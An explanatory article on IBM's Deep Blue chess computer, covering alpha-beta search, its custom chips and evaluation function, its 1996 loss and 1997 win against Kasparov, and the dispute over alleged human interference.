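# IBM's Deep Blue: the matches with Kasparov and what they showed about AI

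## Where did Deep Blue come from, and why did it lose in 1996?

Deep Blue was a chess computer that a small team at IBM built in the 1990s to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The first version lost a six-game match to Kasparov in Philadelphia in 1996 by 4 points to 2. The second version won the 1997 rematch in New York by 3½ to 2½, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match under tournament conditions. The project grew out of a chip that a graduate student, Feng-hsiung Hsu, began designing at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. Deep Blue's basic method goes back to a scheme that the mathematician Claude Shannon set out in 1949.

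### How a computer plays chess

In Shannon's scheme, the machine tries each of its legal moves, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, producing a branching set of positions called the search tree. A move by one side is a ply, so a full move in chess is two plies. A typical position offers about 38 moves, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38. No computer can follow the tree to the end of the game, so the search stops at some depth and an evaluation function, a formula that looks no further ahead, scores the positions there. Scores are usually measured in pawns, so +1 means the machine is ahead by about a pawn. A crude formula just adds up the pieces, while a better one also counts things like a safe king or well-placed pawns.

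The machine then works back from those scores to choose a move. Suppose it has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Score for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | first | +1 |
| A | second | +3 |
| B | first | −2 |
| B | second | +6 |

A competent opponent will never allow the +6. After A the opponent picks the reply worth +1, and after B the one worth −2. Under the rule called minimax, the machine should play the move whose worst outcome is best, which here is A.

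Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. Once the machine has calculated that A guarantees +1, it scores the first reply to B at −2 and stops. The opponent can already hold B below +1, so the fourth position doesn't need a score. The saving depends on searching the better move first, through luck or good guessing. A machine that began with B would have had to score all four positions. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that, with good ordering, alpha-beta search gets roughly twice as deep as plain minimax. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about six instead of 38.

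Stopping at a fixed depth also causes errors. If the last move searched captures a knight, the search misses the recapture and the score is badly wrong. Programs therefore follow sequences of captures past the normal limit until the position is quiet. At the start of the game, they play from an opening book, a prepared list of positions and moves, instead of searching.

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where only the difference between two ratings matters. If *D* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

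$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

In the 1970s programmers found that each extra ply of search (one move by one side) added about 200 points to a program's rating, and from then on they tried to make their programs search faster. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76 per game, compared with 0.5 for equal players, and a 350-point lead raises it to 0.88.

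### From ChipTest to Deep Thought

Hsu's contribution was to generate moves faster with far less hardware. Hitech, the strongest special-purpose machine of the mid-1980s and also from Carnegie Mellon, generated its moves on 64 chips, one for each square of the board. In June 1985 Hsu concluded that a single chip could generate them all. The design took six months and borrowed its basic layout from Belle, an earlier chess machine at Bell Laboratories. According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), the finished chip could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64-chip array.

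Thomas Anantharaman, a fellow student, had written a toy chess program and connected it to the chip. Murray Campbell, who had played competitive chess, and Andreas Nowatzyk joined soon after. They had no sponsor and no supervising professor. In the seven weeks before the 1986 North American computer championship, they scrounged parts worth at most $1,000 and built ChipTest, which finished with an even score. A year later, faster and with most of its bugs fixed, it won the event with a perfect score. By then it also used a search extension Hsu had devised, which looked further ahead in positions where one side had only one good reply.

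The successor, Deep Thought, cost about $5,000 in seed money from Hsu's adviser. In 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, becoming the first computer to defeat a grandmaster in a tournament game. Its evaluation function had about 120 adjustable parameters, and Nowatzyk wrote software that automatically set them to the values that best matched the machine's choices to the moves in 900 master games. The team admitted that the function was still cruder than those in the best commercial chess computers, but Deep Thought won by searching further ahead.

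Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu later listed the speeds of the whole family in their paper *Deep Blue* (2002):

| Machine | Year | Positions searched per second |
|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 50,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 700,000 to 2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 4 to 7 million |
| The 1996 machine | 1996 | 50 to 100 million |

### The first meeting with Kasparov

Kasparov played two games against Deep Thought in New York in October 1989 and won both, even though he faced an experimental six-processor version that could examine more than two million positions a second. He had studied the machine's earlier games and found that it handled slow positional pressure and unfamiliar openings badly. Keene's chess column from that week, *Deep end*, describes the first game as a gradual strangling in which the computer, playing White, still rated the position as equal around move 27,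 when it was already strategically lost and had nothing useful to do. It moved its king back and forth. In the more violent second game, Kasparov won the machine's queen on move 18, but the computer played 19 more moves before resigning. This led Kasparov to suggest that somebody teach it how to resign, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989).

The score was no surprise. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) put the rating gap at roughly 350 points, which by the Elo formula gives Kasparov about 1.8 points out of 2. The paper then added another 200 points for Kasparov's preparation and estimated the speed needed to close a gap of 550. At 200 points a ply, that gap is worth about three more plies. Each ply requires six times the speed, so three require 216 times. Multiplying Deep Thought's 700,000 positions a second by 216 gives about 150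 million. The estimate assumes that each new ply would add as much strength as the last, but nobody knew whether it would.

### IBM and the 1996 machine

A machine of that size was beyond a group of students. Hsu, Campbell and Anantharaman moved to IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, north of New York City, to keep working towards a computer of world championship strength. (According to the team's own account, Hsu and Campbell arrived shortly before the 1989 match; according to some others, they moved after it.) IBM wanted to learn how to make many processors work on one problem, and chess was a good test of that. The early plan was to have a thousand chess processors by 1992, but it slipped by years. Anantharaman left in late 1990 and Hoane arrived at about the same time. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane then built Deep Thought 2 as a stopgap.

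Hsu and colleagues concluded from Deep Thought 2 that deeper search did not fix every weakness, and that where the machine lacked long-range chess knowledge, they had to build it into the hardware explicitly. So Hsu spent more than three years on a new chess chip. The old chip had about 36,000 transistors and only generated moves. The new one had over a million and could also search several plies and score positions, which made each chip a complete chess machine.

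The first batch of chips arrived in September 1995 with a serious bug, which caused the team to lose an exhibition game against Xie Jun, then the women's world champion. Revised chips did not arrive until January 1996, a month before the match. The finished machine had 216 chips spread over the 36 nodes of an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer, where each node was roughly a workstation. Reports from the time give slightly different counts. The software searched the first plies of the tree and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the rest.

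*The Last Human Champion?*, by Chabris, the editor of a chess journal, gives the fullest account of the weeks before the match. The team got the use of the whole supercomputer only about two weeks before the first game. They had time for one semiformal test, and the program still failed about once every four hours. Hoane was rewriting central routines four days before the start. IBM had secretly hired Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, after he beat a prototype in training games. Benjamin said that he and Campbell had only begun to teach the program chess knowledge.

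### Philadelphia, February 1996

The match ran from 10 to 17 February under normal tournament time limits, which gave each side two hours for its first forty moves. An IBM scientist sat across the board from Kasparov and relayed the moves to and from the supercomputer in New York State.

The machine won the first game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer at this time limit. On move 23 it offered a pawn to Kasparov, who was playing black, in return for breaking up his pawns and opening lines towards his king. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move", because computers did not give up material for long-term advantage. He later learned that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so it was not sacrificing anything. Kasparov attacked the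 machine's king, but its search found no real threat and it kept taking pawns. He resigned after move 37.

Kasparov won the second game, a long one that the machine played without its opening book because of a configuration error. Games 3 and 4 were draws, leaving the score at 2–2 with two games to play.

In game 5 Kasparov, short of time, offered a draw after 23 moves. The rules left draw offers to the machine's operators, so Hsu telephoned the rest of the team from the board. The computer's evaluation put Kasparov slightly ahead. After a long debate the team declined. According to Chabris, this was mainly because they regarded the match as an experiment and wanted to see the machine play on. Deep Blue immediately made a series of weak moves and lost. Three weeks later the team gave an interview to Scientific American (Horgan, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). Hoane called the refusal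 their only human error, but Campbell was less apologetic and said, "If we'd won everybody would have said we were brilliant."

Kasparov needed only a draw from game 6 and won it in 43 moves. On move 30 one of his pawns attacked a black bishop, and Deep Blue retreated it to the square beside its rook in the corner. Kasparov's pawns then trapped both pieces there. Gserper, in *Why Didn't Firouzja Follow Kasparov's Footsteps?*, repeats a story that Benjamin gasped when he saw the bishop move on the computer's display. At the end Deep Blue was still a pawn ahead, but its pieces could hardly move.

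### What the games exposed

Deep Blue's lack of speed might explain its 1996 loss, but six games are too few to settle the question. In 1995 the team had estimated that the machine would need to search 150 million positions a second against a well-prepared Kasparov, and in 1996 it managed 50 to 100 million. That shortfall is less than one ply, worth somewhere between 45 and 120 rating points by the team's rule of thumb. A score of 2 out of 6 corresponds to a deficit of about 120 points, so at the slow end of the range the shortfall could just about explain the whole result.

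The moves themselves are better evidence, and they suggest that the weakness was in the evaluation function rather than the search depth. Having a bishop and a rook shut in behind a wall of pawns loses no material, and the damage can take twenty moves to show, too far ahead for one more ply of search to reveal. Unless the evaluation function marks the position down for the shut-in pieces, the machine walks into it. Kasparov had worked this out, and after the first game he planned to give the computer nothing concrete to calculate towards, with no material to win and no king to attack. In such positions, he wrote, it "drifts planlessly and gets into trouble." Kasparov had exploited the same weakness in 1989 against Deep Thought, which was at least 25 times slower.

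The other problem was that only Kasparov adapted during the match. He changed style after game 1. The team was allowed to alter the program between games but left its play alone because, as Campbell told Horgan, they had no time to test a change properly. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports a consensus among observers that Kasparov's dominance would have kept growing had the match continued. But Hoane thought Kasparov might already have learned everything there was to learn, and Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the team, pointed out that a human gets tired.

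The interview contains few details about plans. Tan spoke of patching some potholes, and said that IBM had a processor with 128 nodes in the building which they could have used if they had wanted to be more certain of winning. In the end, they did not rely on a bigger computer. Hsu concluded that speed alone had not been enough, so he planned to fit as much chess knowledge as possible on a revised chip and made speed the second priority. The team would be able to adjust the weight of each piece of that knowledge from software, so that if Kasparov found a new weakness in one game, they could address it before the next. Benjamin came back in August 1996 to work on the machine full time.

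## How did the 1997 machine choose a move?

The 1997 machine followed the same plan as the 1996 one, but had more than twice as many chess chips and a redesigned evaluation function. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu explain in *Deep Blue* that after losing to Kasparov they considered the search good enough and spent most of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function. The machine ran on a 30-node IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 16 chess chips on each node, 480 in all. Each revised chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, up from 1.6 to 2 million in 1996.

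### One move, three layers

When the opening book had no move for a position, the machine searched it to a shallow depth, then searched again one ply deeper each time until its time ran out. The repetition adds little time, because each pass takes about six times as long as the one before. It also helps alpha-beta search, because the best move from one pass is a good guess for the first move to try in the next.

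One node, the master, ran the shallowest passes alone and shared the work on the deeper ones with the other 29 nodes, the workers. In the 12-ply search that Hsu (1999) describes, the master searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. It kept a share of these and sent the rest to the workers, which searched four plies further and got about a thousand new positions from each. The chips searched the last four plies (sometimes five), then followed captures and certain checks until the position was quiet. The scores passed back up the tree, and the master played the move with the best score. The software on the nodes handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the depth.

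Sharing the work evenly was difficult, because a position full of captures can take far longer to search than its neighbour. If a chip searched more than 8,000 positions without finishing, the program stopped it and split the job into smaller pieces in software. The master also kept a spare job waiting for each worker. Small differences in timing changed which processor did what, so two searches of the same position could run differently, which made bugs hard to track down.

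### The chess chip

A chip's move generator was effectively a silicon chessboard, an 8 by 8 array with one cell for each square and wires that followed the ways the pieces move. To find a capture, the chip sent signals from all the pieces of the side to move along the lines they attacked. The most valuable enemy piece that received a signal became the target. The target's cell then sent signals back along every line an attacker could have used, and the least valuable attacker on those lines made the capture. So the chip tried a pawn taking a queen before a queen taking a pawn. After the captures, it tried the remaining moves, starting with those near the centre. The circuits worked out every move at once to produce just one, which would be wasteful in software.

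The chip scored positions in two stages. Fast evaluation took one clock cycle and covered the largest factors, mainly the value of each piece adjusted for its square. If that estimate was far too good or far too bad to matter, the chip usually stopped. Otherwise, slow evaluation scanned the board one file (a column of squares) at a time, checking features such as king safety and trapped pieces. This took 11 cycles, but at realistic search depths only about 15% of positions needed it.

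The remaining circuits controlled the search. They used a form of alpha-beta search that determined only whether a position was better or worse than a single test value. That simplified the design, but the node had to run several searches with different test values to get an exact score. The revised chip could also detect repeated positions, which can lead to a draw.

Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. The bigger advantage was that the chip took the same time per position however many chess features the team had built in. In a software evaluation function, a programmer has to decide whether each new feature is worth the lost speed.

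The drawback was that nobody could add a feature to the chip once it was made. The team could still change the weights, as planned, and did so between games in 1997. Hsu had also provided a connection for an external programmable circuit that could recognise new features, but the team ran out of time to use it. The chips also lacked a transposition table, which stores positions already searched to avoid repeating the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position. The nodes had one, so only the last few plies were searched without it.

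In February 1997, an extra queen began appearing in positions deep in Deep Blue's search, according to The New York Times's *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997). The team traced the fault to a new chip and took two weeks to correct for it in software, finishing less than two months before the match.

### How many positions it searched

Marsland's *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (1986) puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at about 35, though some other sources use 38. At 35 moves per position, a brute-force search 12 plies deep would have to score 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, lines of play.

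Alpha-beta search needs far fewer. One good reply is enough to reject a move, but that reply has to hold up against every possible answer, so in the best case much of the tree branches only on every second ply. For a tree with *W* moves in each position and a depth of *D* plies, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that the smallest possible number of final positions is

$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

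where the brackets mean rounding *D*/2 up and down. With 35 moves and 12 plies this comes to 2 × 35⁶ − 1, or about 3.7 × 10⁹.

During the 1997 match the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute. At that rate, the brute-force search would have taken about 850 years and the alpha-beta minimum about 29 seconds. Campbell and colleagues estimate that a three-minute search reached an average depth of 12.2 plies along every line. In three minutes the machine could search about 23 billion positions, six times the minimum. The extra positions presumably came from imperfect move ordering, captures past the last ply and the search extensions described below.

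IBM advertised a higher speed, 200 million positions a second, and IBM's *Deep Blue*, a history page on the company's website, still uses that figure. The speed depended heavily on the position:

| Measure | Positions per second |
|---|---|
| Average in tactical positions, with long forcing lines | about 100 million |
| Average in the 1997 match, searches over one minute | 126 million |
| Typical in quieter positions | close to 200 million |
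| Highest sustained speed in the match | 330 million |
| All 480 chips at full speed | about 1 billion |

The advertised speed of 200 million positions per second is what the machine reached in quiet positions. The figure also suited IBM's publicity, which said the machine was twice as fast as the year before, because the 1996 machine had reached 100 million at best. Hsu's conference slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, even give 200 million as the average. The exaggeration hardly matters for the chess, because if each extra ply takes six times the work, searching 200 million positions per second instead of 126 million adds only about a quarter of a ply.

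One reason for the gap between 200 million and a billion positions per second is that alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors. It uses the score of the first move to decide which other branches to skip, so the other chips must either sit idle until that score is ready or start early and search positions that a single chip would have skipped. In tests with 24 chips on one node, the search ran about 18 times as fast as with one chip in quiet positions, an efficiency of 75%, but only about 7 times as fast in tactical ones. For the full machine, Campbell and colleagues had only indirect evidence, which suggested an efficiency of about 12% in quiet positions and 8% in tactical ones. By that estimate, the 480 chips did the work of about 58 in quiet positions and 38 in tactical ones.

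In 1995 Hsu and colleagues were planning a much faster machine than the one they eventually built. It would have had 1,024 chips and, at an assumed efficiency of 30%, searched about a billion positions a second. The team left the parallel search code largely unchanged between the two matches, although Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster. That decision seems sensible, because even a fourfold speedup would have added less than one ply to the search depth.

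### Searching further along forcing lines

Strong players calculate a few forcing lines much further than any machine can search all lines. The team took this seriously after Mike Valvo, an International Master, beat Deep Thought in a correspondence match by looking significantly further ahead. They designed the 1997 machine to search every line to a minimum depth, to guard against simple mistakes, and to search further where the moves were forced.

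A move is forced when it's much better than every alternative, for example when only one move saves the queen. Ideally the machine would add two plies for every forcing move and its forced reply, but then the search would practically never end. The team instead used a rule they called dual credit, in which forced moves earn credit in steps of a quarter of a ply, with more credit near the start of the line. If a player has only one legal move, it can earn up to two plies. A position with two or three good moves earns less. The machine also gives credit for serious threats, which it detects by letting one side pass and checking whether that side quickly loses.

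Credit accumulates along a line and buys extra depth only when it exceeds a limit of 2:

$$\text{extra plies} = \lceil \text{credit} - 2 \rceil$$

The brackets again mean rounding up, so a credit of 2.5 extends the search by one ply and 3.25 extends it by two. A single forced move usually adds no depth, because the ordinary search can get past it, but a series of forced moves, as in a long attack on the king, adds a lot.

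The machine keeps a separate credit total for each side. When one side uses credit, the other loses the same amount, though its total never falls below zero. For example, if White has 2.5 and Black has 1.75, searching one ply deeper leaves White with 1.5 and Black with 0.75. The totals are separate because both sides' best moves may be forced to some degree, and a single combined total would grow so quickly that the search would become unmanageably large.

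A move also never counts as forced if it fails low, meaning that deeper search shows it to be worse than the machine had estimated. Otherwise the machine could waste its extensions on bad lines that the losing side would have avoided earlier.

These extensions typically made the rest of the search two plies shallower, but they let the machine search some lines to about 40 plies. Campbell and colleagues tested a single-node version on a position from game 5 of the 1997 match that didn't look tactical. They estimated that the longest lines in a nominal 12-ply search reached 30 to 40 plies, and concluded that the position was "rather tactical after all".

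The machine used a similar idea to manage its clock. Its normal time for a move was roughly the time left divided by the number of moves left before the time limit, minus a reserve for technical trouble. It went on searching past that point in any of three situations:

- The best move's score had dropped by at least 0.15 of a pawn since the previous pass.
- The best move seemed to be failing low, and the search had not yet settled the matter.
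- Another move looked as if it might turn out better.

The extra time could not exceed about a third of what remained on the clock. The machine often ran over its normal time but reached this limit only once in the 1997 match. Schaeffer and Plaat report that it spent about 15 minutes on a bishop move in game 2 that was later disputed, after its original choice had failed low.

### What the evaluation function measured

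The evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 features, compared with 6,400 in 1996. Some were as simple as a certain piece standing on a certain square. Others addressed problems from the 1996 games or from Benjamin's test games. These included penalties for trapped rooks and bishops, which had led to Deep Blue's loss in game 6 in Philadelphia.

Campbell and colleagues explain one part of the function in detail, a table called "rooks on files". Rooks are strongest on files with no pawns in the way. For each file, the chip determined five properties:

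| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Whether an enemy pawn is on the file | 2 |
| How well the enemy guards that pawn or, if there isn't one, the far end of the file | 4 |
| Whether one of the side's own pawns is on the file | 2 |
| How many of the side's rooks there are not behind its own pawns (0, 1 or 2) | 3 |
| How close the file is to the centre | 4 |

Multiplying these gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations. The chip had one table for White and one for Black, each with an entry for every combination. For example, a lone rook on an open central file with a safe path to the far end had a different entry from the same rook facing an enemy pawn protected by another pawn.

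The chip added the value in the entry to the total score. If the file was next to the enemy king, the chip also multiplied the value by a number between 0.5 and 2 and counted the result towards king safety. The multiplier depended on whether the two kings had castled on the same side. King safety counted for less as pieces left the board, and for almost nothing in the endgame. As a result, the machine tended to exchange pieces when its own king was in more danger than its opponent's.

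A pawn normally blocks the rook behind it, but the table treated a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn as only half a block, so the rook got about half the value of an open file. This addressed a problem Benjamin had noticed: whenever the machine could open a file for its rook by exchanging pawns, it did so too early. Because the score now included some credit for the rook before the exchange, exchanging immediately raised it by less. According to Campbell and colleagues, this feature was critically important in game 2.

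The team set most of the weights by hand and used automatic methods in two places. One program varied the weights of selected features in the 1996 machine to find those that would not settle on a value. The team took this as a sign that a feature needed more context, and redesigned several, including rooks on files and king safety. The other program tuned the weights for the pawns sheltering a king. Its method, developed by Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a strong backgammon program, adjusts the weights so that an expert's chosen move scores higher than the alternatives. The hand-set values for these weights turned out to be consistently too low, so the team raised them before the match.

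An accident provides some evidence that all this knowledge mattered. Early in 1997 a hardware bug slowed a single test chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a PC. It still won all ten of its games against two of the top commercial programs, which speed can't explain. But Hsu noticed that the chips kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in those programs, so the games are a poor guide to how the machine would do against Kasparov. The full machine never played anyone else, but a single-node version with 24 chips played the grandmasters working on the project, which was a better test. It outscored them by more than three to one.

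### Books and databases

For the first moves of a game, the machine used an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Benjamin did most of the work on it, with help from the grandmasters Nick De Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas. They mostly chose complicated tactical openings, which suited the machine, and had the machine check every position overnight. Before each game, the team picked a repertoire based on the state of the match and put last-minute changes in a small "override" book. They prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from Kasparov, but none of the lines they prepared specifically for him came up in 1997.

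A small opening book of four thousand positions was enough because the team also had the extended book, which drew on 700,000 games. If grandmasters had already played from the current position, the machine gave their moves bonuses or penalties. A move got a higher bonus if many strong players had chosen it, if they had played it recently and won, or if commentators had praised it. The bonus could be up to half a pawn. The machine would play a move with a bonus of 0.1 pawns unless its search found another that was more than 0.1 pawns better. When one move's bonus was much larger than the others', the machine could play it without searching. In game 2 of the 1996 match, when the opening book was missing, the extended book kept the machine on known lines until move 13.

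The extended book worked only when the exact position had occurred before. The team also tried to find similar positions by adapting Flash, a program that detects similarities in genetic patterns. They gave up because a difference on one square can change everything in chess, which Hoane told The New York Times is "just too chaotic."

The machine had endgame databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces, counting pawns and kings, and some with six. They recorded whether each position was lost, so a search that reached one could use a certain result instead of an estimate. The databases hardly mattered in the match. The machine came close to needing them only in game 4, and the endgame knowledge built into its chips was already enough to identify the draws that might have arisen.

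### What the team left undone

Campbell and colleagues acknowledged that the tuning of the evaluation function was "far from complete", that the chips still wasted most of their capacity, and that using the external circuit would have made the chips more flexible. The chips also ran only simple search extensions. Hsu wanted them to run the full set, and some experiments suggested that this would make the machine significantly stronger, but he thought it too risky to attempt in the time available.

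Alpha-beta search skips only branches that can't affect the result. A program can also take the riskier shortcut of skipping branches that probably won't affect it, but the 1997 machine did this only in a few limited ways. It abandoned a line if the same position could have arisen from a different move earlier, and its chips could skip irrelevant moves in the last few plies before the capture search. It did not use null-move pruning, in which the program lets one side pass. If that side's position is still too good for the opponent to have allowed it, the program assumes that a real move would be at least as good and skips the full search. The assumption occasionally fails, because in some positions any move makes things worse. The 1997 machine used passes only to detect threats. When the team designed the hardware, they didn't think the early research justified the risk of missing something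 simple. By 2001 they accepted that more pruning might have improved the search significantly.

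## How did Deep Blue win in 1997, and did a human help it?

The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in a Manhattan office tower. Kasparov played on the 35th floor while up to 500 spectators watched on screens in a ground-floor auditorium. The winner would take $700,000 of a $1.1 million prize fund. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six.

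| Game | White | Moves | Result | Kasparov – Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3 May) | Kasparov | 45 | Kasparov won | 1 – 0 |
| 2 (4 May) | Deep Blue | 45 | Deep Blue won | 1 – 1 |
| 3 (6 May) | Kasparov | 48 | Draw | 1½ – 1½ |
| 4 (7 May) | Deep Blue | 56 | Draw | 2 – 2 |
| 5 (10 May) | Kasparov | 49 | Draw | 2½ – 2½ |
| 6 (11 May) | Deep Blue | 19 | Deep Blue won | 2½ – 3½ |

Kasparov knew little about his opponent. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, he told the chess journalist Peter Doggers that he had insisted on seeing Deep Blue's games beforehand and IBM had agreed, but the contract covered only games from official competitions, and there weren't any. He called his failure to read the contract closely "very stupid". Without games to study, he prepared for a typical chess program, planning to avoid early fights and wait for positional mistakes.

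### The bug in game 1

The plan worked only in game 1. Kasparov gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and his remaining pawns slowly became unstoppable. On move 44, in a lost position, Deep Blue moved a rook to the far end of the board (44...Rd1 in chess notation, where the dots mark a move by Black). The move did nothing to stop the pawns, and its team resigned a move later.

Campbell later explained the move to the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) and to the radio reporter Stephanie Foo for *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014). He said the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second a bug made it switch to a random one. Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, identifies the bug as one the team had already met in a training game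 against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. The intended move was a rook check, 44...Rf5. The bug probably didn't change the result, since White also wins after the check in the analysis that accompanies ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*.

According to Nate Silver, quoted in Boyd (2015), Kasparov decided that such a strange move "must be a sign of superior intelligence", and this belief shook his confidence for the rest of the match. Campbell offered Foo a similar theory but said he didn't know whether it was true. Kasparov rejected it through his aide Mig Greengard, who told Foo that the move had not affected Kasparov.

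The evidence from 1997 favours Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant after game 1, and they thought the machine had played exactly as he expected. Michael Khodarkovsky, who was on Kasparov's team, gives the same impression in *A new era*, which he wrote with Shamkovich, another chess master. They write that Deep Blue played game 1 the way they were used to seeing a computer play, and that the contrast with game 2 alarmed them.

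In a 2012 Wired article, Klint Finley attributed the famous move in game 2 to the bug, but Campbell was talking about game 1.

### Game 2

Kasparov, playing Black, chose a slow opening in which pawns blocked the centre. Programs usually played such positions badly, but Deep Blue spent twenty moves improving its pieces while Kasparov's sat on his back two rows. It lined up both rooks behind its pawn on the a-file, the leftmost column of the board, before opening it.

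On move 36, Deep Blue could have won two pawns by bringing its queen into Kasparov's position (36.Qb6). But while the queen was away, Kasparov could have pushed the pawn that was blocking his own bishop, which would have opened lines for his queen and bishop towards the white king. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns to open the a-file (36.axb5). It then put its bishop directly in front of the pawn Kasparov needed to push (37.Be4), which left him with no active plan.

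Strong human players will pass up a quick gain like this to keep the opponent helpless. Kasparov had been counting on Deep Blue to take the pawns, as other computers of the time did. In notes reprinted in *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015), the grandmaster John Nunn observed that the leading PC programs Fritz and Hiarcs went for the material immediately.

Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move. Within hours, players on the internet found that he could have drawn by bringing his queen into White's position (45...Qe3). Deep Blue could have taken his bishop, but Kasparov would then have had perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other side can't escape. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him, after he had had a glass of wine. He thought for five minutes before conceding they were right. He told Doggers that he would have tried the queen move against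 a human, but he assumed a computer could not have overlooked it.

### The accusation

Kasparov began game 3 with an odd first move to get the machine out of its opening book. He built up a strong position but only drew. Afterwards he talked to the audience mostly about game 2. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he suggested that humans might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He argued that only the best players in the world could find 37.Be4, and that a machine able to find it could not have missed an "easy" draw eight moves later. He repeated the charge after game 6. In the following days he said, "I have to imagine human interference, or I want to see an explanation."

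Kasparov never offered direct evidence that a human had helped Deep Blue. He argued from the style of its play, so the question is whether the machine could have produced both the good move and the bad one on its own.

Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue took about 15 minutes to play 37.Be4, after 37.Qb6 had failed low. Kasparov remembers 14 minutes. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich place the long think two moves earlier, before a bishop capture, and describe it as one of the inconsistencies that made Kasparov's team suspicious. The machine's time rules allowed for such a pause on either move, but a long pause would also be expected if someone had stopped to ask a grandmaster, so the timing is weak evidence either way.

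Search depth is more informative. In Nunn's main line after 36.Qb6, Kasparov's freeing pawn move comes on the sixth ply, well within the 12 that the machine usually searched. Schaeffer, who had written a world-class checkers program, and Plaat also saw nothing that a program couldn't do, though they were impressed by how well the machine had weighed the pawns against Kasparov's counterplay.

The draw was harder to find. Kasparov would have had to play three quiet moves and then give enough checks to show that White's king couldn't escape them. Schaeffer and Plaat judged that this line was slightly deeper than the machine could search. So one limit on search depth explains both moves that Kasparov thought incompatible. The missed draw is weaker evidence against a human helper, because Kasparov, probably the best player alive, missed it too.

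Benjamin's work with Deep Blue and the design of its chips also explain the slow build-up before move 36. Benjamin (2007) recalled spending a great deal of time forcing the machine to play blocked positions and teaching it to open them with pawn moves. He credited that work for 26.f4, a pawn advance that commentators admired. He also thought that the commercial programs of 1997 would not have put both rooks on the a-file before opening it. The rooks-on-files table in Deep Blue's chips rewarded placing them there first.

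Later programs have made the moves look less mysterious still:

- Around 2001 Vladimir Kramnik, who had by then taken the world title from Kasparov, went through the match with Fritz on a laptop. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018) he recalls that Fritz agreed with Deep Blue nine times out of ten when a move depended on calculation.
- In 2007 a reader wrote to Benjamin that every program he had tried found 37.Be4 instantly. Fritz 10 disagreed with Deep Blue on only three moves in the game: 26.f4, 36.axb5 and the final mistake.
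- Albert Silver found that the top programs of 2015 all chose 36.axb5. They also had no objection to 36.Qb6, as long as White followed it with the bishop move instead of grabbing the second pawn.

Albert Silver's result undercuts the accusation in a different way from the other two. It shows that Deep Blue had more than one good option at move 36, so it did not need a single inspired decision to keep its advantage. None of these results proves what happened in 1997, because a program finding a move years later shows only that a machine can find it.

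### What the logs can prove

Kasparov asked IBM for printouts of the machine's calculations. Two weeks after the match he complained that he still did not have all of them. IBM gave Benjamin copies in 1997 and eventually put the logs on its website. In the comments under Albert Silver's article, Benjamin wrote that nobody at IBM had thought publication mattered, because only conspiracy theorists cared, and he asked why IBM should have to prove a negative.

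Benjamin also said that in the logs, every move Deep Blue played was its first choice immediately beforehand. Another commenter replied that IBM could have added the moves before printing, and that only a demonstration on the same machine with the same settings would be convincing. The first objection is fair, because IBM released the logs late and nobody else held a copy, so they can't rule out tampering.

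The log still has some value as evidence. Its times have to match a clock that Kasparov's side was also watching, and its scores and lines have to be ones that a machine searching to that depth could plausibly produce. Anyone with a modern chess program can look for a line that makes no sense, so a forger in 1997 would have had to get all of this right without knowing what later programs would find. A demonstration would have been less decisive than the commenter thought, because Deep Blue's searches were not exactly repeatable.

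Kasparov remembers Deep Blue rating 37.Be4 at about half a pawn in its favour, while the alternative won up to three pawns. He wanted to see the calculation in which Black's counterplay was worth two and a half pawns, and says IBM never showed him. His request was reasonable, but IBM may not have had a simple explanation, since each score combined thousands of features.

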